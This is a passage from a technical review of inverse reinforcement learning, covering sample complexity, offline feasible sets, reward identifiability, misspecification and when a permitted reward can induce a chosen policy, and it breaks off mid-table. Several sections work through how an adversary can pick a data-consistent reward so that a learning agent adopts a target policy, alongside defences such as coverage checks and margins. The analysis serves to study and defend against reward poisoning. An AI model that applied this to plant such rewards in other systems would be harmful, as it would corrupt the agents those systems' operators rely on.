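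That rate grows with S, while the lower bound grows with S², so with enough states AceIRL would need fewer samples than the lower bound. This isn't a contradiction, because Lindner and colleagues measure error by how well the resulting policy performs rather than by the reward entries. Metelli and colleagues add that the AceIRL rate holds for a pair of reference rewards fixed in advance. Sampling errors at different next states largely cancel for a fixed reward, but they add up for the worst reward chosen after sampling. Lindner and colleagues word their criterion to cover every reward in both sets, but the rate probably shouldn't be read as a guarantee that strong.

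In simulations, active exploration helped most where some states were hard to reach. In an environment with four long paths, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to find a reasonably good policy, compared with about 17,800 for random exploration and 1,900 for uniform queries to a generative model. In a small gridworld, AceIRL did no better than random exploration.

### Fixed datasets and missing coverage

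Often the observer can't explore at all and has only a dataset that someone else collected. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, show that in this case even infinite data may not determine the feasible set. If no trajectory contains a certain action in a certain state, the observer never learns where that action leads, and whether a reward fits can depend on it. They replace the feasible set with two sets that the data can determine:

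- the inner set, containing rewards that fit the expert under every transition model consistent with the data;
- the outer set, containing rewards that fit under at least one such model.

The true feasible set lies between them, and no learnable sets enclose it more tightly.

Suppose the only data from the two rooms come from the expert, who starts in A. The observer sees A-move and B-stay but never A-stay or B-move, and can't assume that an action called "stay" keeps the agent where it is. If each entry of the reward is between 0 and 1, the inner set contains about 20% of the possible rewards and the outer set about 34%, compared with 29% for the true feasible set.

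An adversary can exploit the gap between the sets. The reward (0.9, 1, 0.5, 0) is in the outer set because the expert's policy would be optimal if A-stay led to B. In the real rooms, A-stay leads back to A, and an agent with this reward strictly prefers the target policy of staying in both rooms. An adversary who may choose any reward consistent with the data can therefore induce the target policy without forging any records.

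Unvisited states leave even more freedom in the reward. If there were a third room that no trajectory entered, the observer couldn't rule out that it was inaccessible, so the outer set would allow any reward there, however large. An agent trained with a large reward there would try to enter it.

The inner set is also rather uninformative when the data come only from a deterministic expert. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward function in it gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state, so the observer can never confirm that the expert gave up immediate reward for a later gain. For example, (0.3, 0, 1, 0) fits the expert in the real rooms, but it is outside the inner set because the expert forgoes 0.3 by leaving A. If the observer learns that A-stay leads back to A, (0.3, 0, 1, 0) enters the inner set and the adversary's (0.9,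 1, 0.5, 0) leaves the outer set.

The observer must also estimate the inner and outer sets from finite data, and a plain estimate can make either set too large or too small. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO considers every transition model within a margin of error around the observed frequencies. It shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true set of feasible rewards contains the inner set and lies within the outer one. This caution requires more samples, especially when the data rarely cover the expert's path.

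The number of expert trajectories needed doesn't depend on ε, because each step of the expert's path only has to appear in them once. If the rarest step appears in 1% of trajectories, about 300 trajectories give a 95% chance of seeing it.

PIRLO was tested on simulated highway driving by ten people, with the data reduced to 80 states and 3 actions. A reward for copying the driver was in the inner set for all ten drivers. A hand-written reward that penalised lane changes, a car in front and an occupied right lane was in the outer set for six drivers and in the inner set for none. Its exact opposite was outside both sets for every driver. So the data could rule out an absurd reward but couldn't confirm a sensible one. The copying reward would also have fallen outside the inner sets if some awkward records had not been removed.

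### Grading rewards instead of sorting them

The feasible set excludes rewards that narrowly fail to fit the expert as well as those that fail badly. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues grade rewards by the expert's shortfall, which is the best achievable score under the reward minus the expert's score. If the expert is a diner who picks a muffin over cake, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for cake has a shortfall of 0.01, while a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for cake has a shortfall of 1.

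This grading helps most when there are many states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set can require at least one expert sample for every state, even in a linear MDP, where a short list of known features determines all the rewards and transitions. Their example lasts one step and has two actions. The features give the first action the same reward θ in every state and the second a reward of 0. Any θ from 0 to 1 fits if the expert takes the first action everywhere, but only θ = 0 fits if it takes the second action in even one state, so an observer who skips one state could get the whole set wrong. The shortfall hardly changes, because with 1,000 equally likely starting states that one exception adds at most 0.001 to it.

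The CATY-IRL algorithm tests one reward at a time. It averages the expert's score over the demonstrations, estimates the best achievable score from its own exploration, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. In linear MDPs, the number of samples needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But when every state has separate rewards and transitions, grading rewards this way still requires a number of exploration samples that grows with S².

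Missing coverage affects the shortfall as well. With a fixed dataset the observer can only report its smallest and largest values over the transition models that fit the data. These are the values for expert-only data in the two rooms, starting in A:

| Reward | Inner set | Outer set | Shortfall the data allow | Shortfall in the real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | inside | inside | 0 | 0 |
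| (0.3, 0, 1, 0) | outside | inside | 0 to 0.3 | 0 |
| (0.9, 1, 0.5, 0) | outside | inside | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | outside | outside | 1 | 1 |

The two middle rewards look identical to the observer, although one fits the expert and the other produces the target policy.

### Judging an estimate

An observer who has to decide whether to rely on an estimated reward can work through three checks.

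1. Check coverage before computing anything. List the states that no trajectory visits and the actions that nobody tried in the states that were visited, and count how often the rarest step of the expert's path appears. In the two rooms this list contains A-stay and B-move, and one record of each would settle where they lead if the observer knows that actions always have the same result.
2. Report the inner and outer sets, or at least where the candidate reward falls. A reward between the two is undecided, and more trajectories of the same kind may never settle it. The observer needs data on the missing actions.
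3. State the tolerance together with the reward scale, the starting state and the failure probability δ. If the estimated shortfall may be wrong by ε and the largest acceptable shortfall is Δ, accepting only estimates up to Δ − ε keeps out unacceptable rewards, and accepting estimates up to Δ + ε avoids rejecting acceptable ones. An observer worried about an adversary would normally choose the stricter cutoff.

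An adversary can still exploit the tolerance for mistakes under the stricter cutoff, because a Δ of 0.3 admits (0.9, 1, 0.5, 0) even with complete coverage and no sampling error. A Δ of zero would exclude that reward, but then any sampling error could make the observer reject the true one.

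## How far the true reward can be identified

Suppose the observer has unlimited data, has seen every action in every state and knows the transition probabilities exactly. The observer then makes no estimation errors but still can't single out the true reward. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. For example, an observer who only wants an agent to copy the expert in the same two rooms already knows enough.

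### What unlimited data leave open

In the formula r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a), an optimal expert's behavior does not determine the values V or the penalties ζ on actions the expert never takes. The observer therefore can't detect three kinds of change to the true reward.

Scaling a reward is the simplest change that leaves behavior the same. An agent with the reward (0, 0, 10, 0) behaves exactly like one with (0, 0, 1, 0).

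Potential shaping adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policies, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). Some papers reverse both signs, which makes no difference because Φ can be any function. If Φ is 1 in A and 0 in B, shaping changes the true reward to (0.5, 1, 1, −0.5). Every policy is then worth 1 more starting from A and the same starting from B, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

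The penalties on untaken actions are the third source. The reward (0, 1, 1, 0) has a penalty of 1 for staying in A and 1 for leaving B, while the true reward has penalties of ½ and 1½. No combination of shaping and rescaling turns one into the other, because shaping does not change the penalties and rescaling preserves their ratio, which is 1 to 1 for this reward and 1 to 3 for the true one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. They group together all rewards that would produce the same data, then ask whether every reward in a group gives the same answer in the intended use. If so, the use tolerates the ambiguity. Applied to rewards that depend on the state and action, the test gives these results:

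| Use of the inferred reward | Unknown scale | Unknown shaping | Unknown penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best policy in the same environment | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Ranking all policies there | harmless | harmless | can mislead |
| Weighing the reward against a separate cost there | can mislead | harmless | can mislead |
| Planning in a changed environment | harmless | can mislead | can mislead |

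The second row matters even to someone who only wants a good policy because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum. For example, the reward (0, 2, 1, 0.4) fits the expert. Starting in A, the expert's policy is worth 3 under this reward, and moving at every step is worth 2.93. A learner that reached 97% of the best possible score might therefore move back and forth forever, which earns nothing under the true reward.

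### Experts that randomise

If an expert sometimes takes inferior actions, and takes worse ones less often in a known way, an observer can infer how inferior each action is from how often the expert takes it. The standard model is an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises its reward plus a bonus at each step for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where λ sets the weight of variety relative to reward.

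The reward formula for this agent follows in a few steps. In state s, the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a) - \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

At the maximum, the quantity in brackets must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. The average of these equal quantities is the value V(s), which now includes the bonuses, so each of them equals V(s). That gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging gives

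$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The term λ log π(a|s) replaces the free penalty −ζ(s, a), and the observer can compute it from how often the expert takes each action. Cao and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any policy giving every action nonzero probability and any choice of V, exactly one reward produces that policy with those values. The remaining ambiguity is therefore one free number per state, which is potential shaping.

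In the two rooms, an expert with the true reward and a λ of about 0.587 stays in A a third of the time and leaves B one time in twelve. If the observer puts these frequencies into the formula and eliminates V(A) and V(B), two equations remain:

$$\text{A-stay} - \tfrac12\,\text{A-move} - \tfrac12\,\text{B-stay} = -\tfrac12$$

$$\text{A-stay} - \text{A-move} + \text{B-stay} - \text{B-move} = 1$$

The two equations together fix the penalties at their true values, ½ and 1½. The reward (0, 2, 1, 0.4) fits the deterministic expert perfectly but fails both equations. The second equation also shows that the reward does not depend only on the state, since the left-hand side would then be zero. An observer who had assumed a state-only reward would therefore see the mistake, which a deterministic expert would not have revealed.

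The observer needs λ only to set the scale of the reward. An observer who assumes twice the correct λ infers twice the correct reward, plus a shaping term, and still ranks all policies correctly.

Noise in a judge's comparisons also helps identify the reward. When a judge who never errs compares two short stretches of behaviour, we learn only which is better. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge who errs more often when the stretches' total rewards are close. We can then infer the size of the differences from the error rates, so unlimited comparisons by this judge determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including its scale.

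Entropy is unusual among bonuses for variety because it guarantees that every action keeps some probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a single state and two actions worth 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, the agent takes the better action 88% of the time. With a penalty on the sum of the squared probabilities instead, the agent always takes the better action, so the observer can't tell how much worse the other one is.

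A safety limit has a similar effect. If an entropy bonus would lead the agent to take the better action 88% of the time, but the limit allows at most 75%, the agent takes it 75% of the time. It would do the same if that action were worth 20, so its behaviour no longer shows how much more the action is worth. In general, the rewards that fit a regularised expert differ by shaping, by penalties on actions the expert never takes, and by extra reward for behaviour that a binding limit restricts.

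In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) also start from the entropy formula. They write that their results still hold if any strongly convex function replaces entropy. That claim seems too broad, because the sum of squares is strongly convex. It probably needs the condition that no action's probability falls to zero.

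### A second environment

The remaining shaping ambiguity exists because the expert's choices mix immediate reward with the value of where an action leads. A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor, or different transitions, mixes them in different proportions. Cao and colleagues show that two entropy-regularised experts can then determine the reward up to an added constant. Their condition, which they call value-distinguishing, concerns pairs of functions w and w̃ that satisfy

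$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')] \quad \text{for every } s, a$$

where the tildes mark the second environment. The condition holds if every such pair contains at least one constant function. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this in terms of shaping: the reward stays ambiguous if some non-trivial change counts as potential shaping in both environments at once.

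In the two rooms, a second expert with a discount of 0.9 is enough. Its behaviour confirms the second equation above and adds a new one:

$$\text{A-stay} - 0.1\,\text{A-move} - 0.9\,\text{B-stay} = -0.9$$

Subtracting this from the first equation shows that B-stay is 1 more than A-move. The other equations then make A-stay and B-move equal to A-move, so the reward is (0, 0, 1, 0) plus a constant. Two deterministic experts wouldn't be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, because agents with the rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) act the same way at both discounts.

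The two environments also have to differ enough to limit the effect of estimation errors. With discounts of 0.5 and 0.51, the subtraction leaves 0.01 × (B-stay − A-move) = 0.01. An error of 0.001 in each equation could then shift the estimated difference by 0.2, compared with 0.005 for discounts of 0.5 and 0.9. Cao and colleagues warn that when policies and transitions are estimated, numerical stability matters as much as the condition itself.

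An observer can sometimes identify the reward from one expert instead of two. If the expert acts for a fixed number of steps with the same reward function at each step, its behaviour changes as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that this change can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the observer knows the final reward, that the expert can reach every state at a common horizon, and that its actions sufficiently vary the time it spends in each state. In the two-room example, two steps from A are enough.

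Rolland and colleagues turn the value-distinguishing condition into a rank calculation. For each action, they place the matrix I − γT for the first environment beside the one for the second, where I is the identity matrix and T holds the action's transition probabilities. They then stack the results for all actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stack (the number of independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. The condition also held for two experts in a 100-square gridworld when their moves went astray at different rates. Because tiny errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank, the paper also gives a safety threshold for estimated probabilities.

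Some environments fail the test however many experts the observer watches. This happens if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does. If the two rooms had a lamp that switched on and off at random, a reward for light would never affect any expert's choices, so watching them could not reveal it. The missing information would do no harm unless the agent later gained control of the lamp.

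A partly identified reward may still be good enough for a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing a third expert there would not further narrow the set of rewards that fit. They tested this in a 400-state gridworld with wind. The observer never recovered the true reward, but after four experts with different winds, further experts added no information, and the recovered reward produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

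In a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, because the firm's productivity changes by itself. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment) made it exactly identifiable. That result depends on the true reward being such a sum.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour want every reward that fits the expert to produce the same behaviour under every safety limit and all transition probabilities close to the original ones, not just in one new environment. For entropy and similar regularisers, they prove that this requires knowing the reward up to a constant. If the reward is unrestricted and there is more than one state, a single expert in one discounted environment isn't enough to determine the reward that precisely.

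### An adversary who picks the reward

If the data are complete and not falsified, the observer requires a strict margin, and the agent optimises fully, then an adversary who chooses a reward to install from those that fit the data can do harm only when the environment changes.

Under the reward (0, 2, 1, 0.4) again, staying in B in the original rooms is worth 2 and leaving is worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.9, so the agent stays. If the door out of A then jams, moving from A leaves the agent in A but still earns 2 per attempt, so A is now worth 4. Leaving B is now worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.4, compared with 2 for staying, so the agent walks into A and pushes at the jammed door forever. An agent with the true reward would stay in B. Because of the adversary's choice, the agent loses its entire value of 2 from B, even though the observer's tests in the original rooms were all correct.

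The damage here comes from the shaping, not the free penalties. If the values stay at their true levels of 1 and 2, no positive penalties will make the agent leave B when the door out of A jams, but shaping alone can. The reward (3, 6, 1, −3) has the true penalties, so even observing an entropy-regularised expert can't rule it out. With the door jammed, A is worth 12 under this reward, so leaving B is worth −3 + 0.5 × 12 = 3, more than staying.

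The free penalties become dangerous when the change affects an action that the expert avoided. Suppose the door out of B jams instead, so that an agent trying to leave B stays there. The reward (0, 0, 1, 1.4) fits the expert with the true values. An agent with this reward now gets 1.4 a step for trying to leave B and only 1 for staying, so it keeps trying to leave, which earns nothing under the true reward.

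Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping is safe in every environment if it depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Shaping causes harm here because the 6 for leaving A in (3, 6, 1, −3) was calculated as if the agent always arrives in B. If the shaping term were recalculated on each step, the agent would receive only 3 for pushing at the jammed door, and it would stay in B.

Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't solve the observer's problem, however. In the original rooms nobody tries to leave A and fails, so the reward for that event could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if inferred rewards may depend on the next state, then for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old data can have any average under the new probabilities.

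One of the observer's two defences is to watch a randomising expert in the changed environment. If the door out of A is jammed, both actions in A lead back to A, so an entropy-regularised expert with the true reward would choose each half the time. The observer would learn that A-stay and A-move have equal rewards, and this together with the earlier equations fixes the reward up to a constant. An expert with the reward (3, 6, 1, −3) would instead choose A-move almost every time.

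The other defence is a larger margin. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the margin is β, and the new next-state probabilities for any state and action differ from the old ones by at most ε in total, the agent keeps the expert's policy whenever

$$\beta > \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This holds because the change can move any action value by at most half the right-hand side, and so the gap between two actions by at most the full right-hand side. At a discount of 0.5, a door that jams 1% of the time has ε = 0.02, so a margin just over 0.04 is enough. For a door that always jams, the formula requires a margin above 4, which is impossible with rewards between 0 and 1.

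### A wrong model of the expert

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the expert turns its reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study what happens when the observer's model of this process is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

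They prove that, for both optimal and entropy-regularised experts, even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor removes any guarantee that the distance is below 0.5, a distance they call very large. Errors in the transition probabilities have the same effect when rewards may depend on the next state. An error in λ is harmless, for the reason given earlier.

Suppose the expert's discount is 0.5 and the observer believes it is 0.49. At 0.49, the reward (102, 200, 1, −98) fits the expert's policy with strictly positive penalties. At the true discount, however, staying in A is worth 204 under this reward and trying the door is worth 202, so the agent stays in A. From B it leaves, because leaving is worth 4 and staying is worth 2. An error of 0.01 in the discount can therefore lead the observer to accept a reward that produces the worst possible behaviour under the true reward.

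This is consistent with the bound of Metelli and colleagues (2023), under which small errors in the transitions move the feasible set only a little. For rewards of limited size, the bound guarantees only that each reward has a close neighbour in the other set, and two close neighbours can rank policies very differently if their penalties are tiny. When the reward in the example is divided by 200, its penalties are only about 0.002 and 0.007 at the assumed discount, so a required margin of 0.01 on that scale would exclude it.

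Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious. An entropy-regularised agent with the reward (0, 0, 0.001, 0) and one with (0, 0, −0.001, 0) both choose almost at random, yet the policies' ranking under one reward is the reverse of their ranking under the other. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who admits all rewards faces this problem under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward.

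These worst-case results show that a small mistake can permit a large error, not that it usually causes one. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the admissible rewards may avoid some of the problem. Still, the results make it risky to rely on exact action frequencies. If a person in B presses the wrong button one time in twelve, an observer using the entropy formula will treat the slips as evidence of a mild preference.

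### Choosing one reward from the set

An observer who can't get more data still has to install some reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups by how they treat the feasible set when the agent must act in a new environment:

- Best-case methods take any reward from the set and hope it is close to the true one.
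- Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss, over all rewards in a bounded part of the set, is smallest. They can be too cautious, and the calculation is hard in general.
- Average-case methods choose the policy with the smallest average loss, after giving each reward a weight.

The observer can minimize average loss by choosing a policy that is optimal for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. A policy's loss is the best achievable value minus the policy's own value. The best achievable value doesn't depend on which policy the observer picks, and a policy's own value is linear in the reward, so its average value equals its value under the average reward.

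The weights are difficult to choose because giving equal weight to all rewards within fixed limits favours some policies before the observer has seen any behaviour. In the two-room example, equal weights make the expert's policy about twice as likely in advance as the policy of staying in both rooms, because the expert's policy has a feasible set about twice as large. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the bounded region so that every policy's share of it has the same volume. They derive a formula for the centroid of each share and an algorithm that estimates the centroid from recorded demonstrations alone.

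As a simplified example of averaging, suppose the weights make the values V average to zero and each free penalty average to 1. The average reward for the expert's behaviour is then (−1, 0, 0, −1), so both departures from that behaviour are penalised equally. An agent with this reward correctly stays in B when the door out of A jams. It also behaves correctly when the door out of B jams, because each failed attempt to leave gives it a reward of −1.

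A rule fixed in advance stops the adversary from choosing the reward, but it can't protect against false demonstrations and doesn't recover the true reward. Although the rule has the smallest average loss over the weighted rewards, its loss under the true reward could still be large.

### Several agents

With several agents, the observer may not even learn what kind of situation they are in. Researchers usually assume that the agents' behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise the feasible rewards for such an equilibrium and point out that a single equilibrium can fit many reward structures.

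Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between left and right, and both always choose left. They may be playing a coordination game, in which each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. They may instead be playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns 1 if both choose left and 2 if both choose right, but if only one chooses left, that agent earns 3 and the other earns 0. Their behaviour is an equilibrium in both games. If someone replaces one agent with a machine that always chooses right, the remaining agent will switch to right in the first game and keep choosing left in the second. The new partner acts as a changed environment, so an adversary who may pick the reward can exploit it just as it exploited the jammed door.

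Freihaut and Ramponi respond by adding entropy to the agents' objectives. They report that this yields a unique equilibrium and preserves the agents' strategic incentives. But uniqueness can't hold for every game and every amount of randomness. In the matching game, three equilibria remain if λ is below ½: both agents mostly choose left, both mostly choose right, or both choose left and right equally often.

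## How to tell whether any permitted reward can induce a chosen policy

If no permitted reward makes the target policy strictly best, an attacker can't induce it, even with an unlimited budget. We can therefore check whether such a reward exists before working out how large a budget the attack would need.

### Free rewards for every state and action

An attacker who can set the reward of each state-action pair separately can induce any deterministic policy. One way is to assign a reward of 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to all other actions, which gives (1, 0, 1, 0) for the target policy. The attacker doesn't need to know the transition probabilities to do this.

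In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use the same construction with every reward lowered by 1. They call the question of whether a suitable reward exists "rather trivial" when the goal is a single deterministic policy. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that if a policy is tied for optimal, adding any positive amount to the reward for its actions makes it the only optimal policy. A narrower class of rewards may not include the adjusted reward.

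No reward can induce a randomised policy in an agent that only maximises reward. If the attacker wants the agent to stay in A half the time, staying and leaving must be equally good, so always staying is also optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no reward can make the only optimal policy.

Entropy regularisation reverses this. An agent with an entropy bonus has a single best policy under any reward, and for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that produces it. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes the agent choose to stay half the time in each room. But such an agent never follows a deterministic policy exactly. With λ at about 0.587, the reward (1, 0, 1, 0) makes it stay 85% of the time and (3, 0, 3, 0) makes it stay 99.4% of the time, so an attacker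 can bring the agent's policy as close to the target as it likes by using larger rewards.

### Rewards that depend only on the room

If the reward depends only on the room, staying put is optimal in both rooms only when they give the same reward, and then every policy is equally good. So no budget is large enough to make the agent strictly prefer the target policy.

When the reward depends only on the room, an action matters only for where it leads, so the agent's choice in each room depends on which room has the higher reward. This holds even if actions sometimes fail, as long as the agent is more likely to remain in a room when it tries to stay than when it tries to move. Room-only rewards can induce two of the four deterministic policies: the expert's, if B has the higher reward, and its reverse, which stays in A and leaves B, if A does.

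We can use a linear program to test any class of rewards defined by linear equations and inequalities. For a fixed target policy, the amount an agent loses by departing from it once is linear in the reward. The program finds the permitted reward that makes the smallest such loss as large as possible, and the target is inducible exactly when the resulting value is positive. With reward entries between 0 and 1, this value is 1 for the target policy if rewards may depend on the action and 0 if they may depend only on the room.

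A room-only reward that induces a policy in one environment may fail to induce it in another. This two-button example is adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In one building, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In a second building, the buttons are swapped. The designer wants the agent to press button 1 in room A and button 2 in room B. This policy takes the agent to A in the first building, so A must have the higher reward there, but it takes the agent to B in the second, so B must have the higher reward. A room-only reward can induce the policy in either building, but no single one can do so in both.

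Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist when rewards may also depend on the action. But no such case exists for a single target policy, because a reward of 1 for the target's actions and 0 for all others induces that policy whatever effects the actions have.

Whether a reward can induce a policy also depends on how the state is defined. If the state records whether the agent has just moved, a reward that depends only on the state can be 1 when the agent has not just moved, and this can induce the policy of staying in both rooms. A defender who relies on a state-only reward therefore has to check what the state contains.

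### Rewards built from features

Many systems have too many states for a separate reward in each. They describe every state-action pair by a short list of numbers, its features φ(s, a), and compute the reward as a weighted sum, w·φ(s, a). The attacker can then change only the weights w. A policy's score becomes

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, w\cdot\varphi(s,a) = w\cdot\mu, \qquad \mu = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\varphi(s,a)$$

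where μ is the policy's expected features. Two policies with the same expected features always tie.

For example, an agent might act once, choosing among three actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). With weights w₁ and w₂, the rewards are w₁, w₂ and the average of the two. An average can't exceed both of the numbers it comes from, so no weights make the third action strictly best. It ties for best only when w₁ = w₂, which makes all three rewards equal. The attacker can induce either of the other two actions by setting its weight higher than the other weight.

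On a graph, the third action lies halfway between the other two, and a linear score along a line segment is highest at an end. In general, a policy is inducible only if its expected features are a corner of the set of expected features that policies can reach. If the weights are unrestricted and no other policy shares the corner, this condition is also sufficient, since any weights strictly inside the corner's normal cone induce the policy. Giving each state-action pair its own feature recovers the case of free rewards, because the reachable set is then the occupancy polytope, which has a deterministic policy at every corner. With fewer features, the polytope collapses to a simpler shape, and some of its corners can end up inside that shape or along an edge.

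This happens in the two rooms. Let the agent be equally likely to start in either room, so that both rooms count.

| Policy | Occupancy (A-stay, A-move, B-stay, B-move) | Share of time in B | Share of steps spent moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in both (target) | (½, 0, ½, 0) | ½ | 0 |
| Move in both | (0, ½, 0, ½) | ½ | 1 |
| Move from A, stay in B (expert) | (0, ¼, ¾, 0) | ¾ | ¼ |
| Stay in A, leave B (reverse) | (¾, 0, 0, ¼) | ¼ | ¼ |

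A reward that depends only on the room can distinguish policies only by the share of time they spend in B. That share can range from ¼ to ¾, with the expert's policy and its reverse at the two ends and the target policy in the middle.

Now suppose the designer adds a feature for moving for a harmless reason, perhaps to penalize energy use. On a graph of the last two columns, the four policies form the corners of a kite, so all four become inducible. If being in B gives a reward of 1, any penalty above 1 for moving makes the agent stay wherever it is, which is the attacker's target policy.

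The restriction may come from the learner's model even when the attacker can alter each reward separately. Suppose the attacker sets the reward to 1 for the third action in the one-step example and 0 for the others. A learner that fits the weights by least squares, with equal amounts of data on each action, gets w₁ = w₂ = ⅓. It predicts ⅓ for every action, so it does not favor the third. A learner that keeps a separate average for each action would pick the third.

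*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) explains that some repeated one-step problems resist attack because the rewards of different actions are linked in this way. Its main example has actions with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the attacker wants the first. That action is a corner, and weights of (0, −1) make it best by giving it a reward of −1 and the others −2. The target therefore passes the existence test, but it still fails the stricter test for attacks that need little total manipulation over long training.

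### Sets of acceptable policies

A designer may accept any of several policies and want a reward that makes exactly those optimal. Abel and colleagues studied this problem for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, action and next state. They found that for some sets of policies, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

Suppose the designer accepts only two policies, staying in both rooms and moving in both. If both policies are optimal, staying and moving must be equally good in each room. The expert's policy of moving from A and staying in B then takes only optimal actions, so it is optimal too, and so is its reverse. Abel and colleagues give an everyday version of this task, "always move the same direction" on a grid.

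Skalse and Abate show that a reward can make exactly the policies in a given set optimal if and only if we can list allowed actions for each state separately so that the set consists of every policy, including randomising ones, that uses only those actions. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the others then works. The four deterministic policies in the two rooms form 15 non-empty sets, and 9 of them meet the condition once we add the randomising policies that use only the allowed actions.

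Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which the acceptable policies may differ in score provided that each beats every unacceptable one. In the two rooms, with equally likely starts, this brings the number of achievable sets to 13. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0) scores moving in both at 0 and the other three policies at ¾ or more. The two sets that remain out of reach are the pair that stays in both or moves in both, and the pair made up of the expert's policy and its reverse. The occupancies in the table explain why:

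$$\tfrac34\,(\text{stay in both}) + \tfrac14\,(\text{move in both}) = \tfrac12\,(\text{expert}) + \tfrac12\,(\text{reverse})$$

Both sides equal (⅜, ⅛, ⅜, ⅛), so the two weighted averages of the scores are equal under any reward. Therefore, no reward can make both policies on one side score higher than both policies on the other.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, generalises this into a test. A single reward and a threshold can separate good policies from bad ones exactly when no weighted average of the good policies' occupancies equals a weighted average of the bad ones'. Miura relates failures of this test to the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, someone who prefers each of two options to each of two others must also prefer any lottery over the first pair to any lottery over the second. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax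 and semantics of goals*, summarise a broader result from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). Under certain assumptions about what it means to prefer a policy, a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about how preferences behave over time.

A designer can use Abel and colleagues' algorithm to check a particular set of acceptable policies. It compares these policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state, then uses a linear program to find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, including the number of acceptable policies. But if the designer instead supplies a list of comparisons between policies and every reward must be 0 or 1, the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves all large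 cases quickly.

The algorithm was also run on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting tested had some sets that were impossible to achieve, and the share of achievable sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

These impossibility results constrain attackers less than designers. An attacker who would accept either staying in both rooms or moving in both can induce one of them. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their attack to a set of targets in this way, picking the target policy with the largest margin.

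### What a designer can conclude

The classes of reward discussed so far, together with one that depends only on the action, compare as follows in the two rooms:

| What the reward may depend on | Permitted rewards | Inducible policies |
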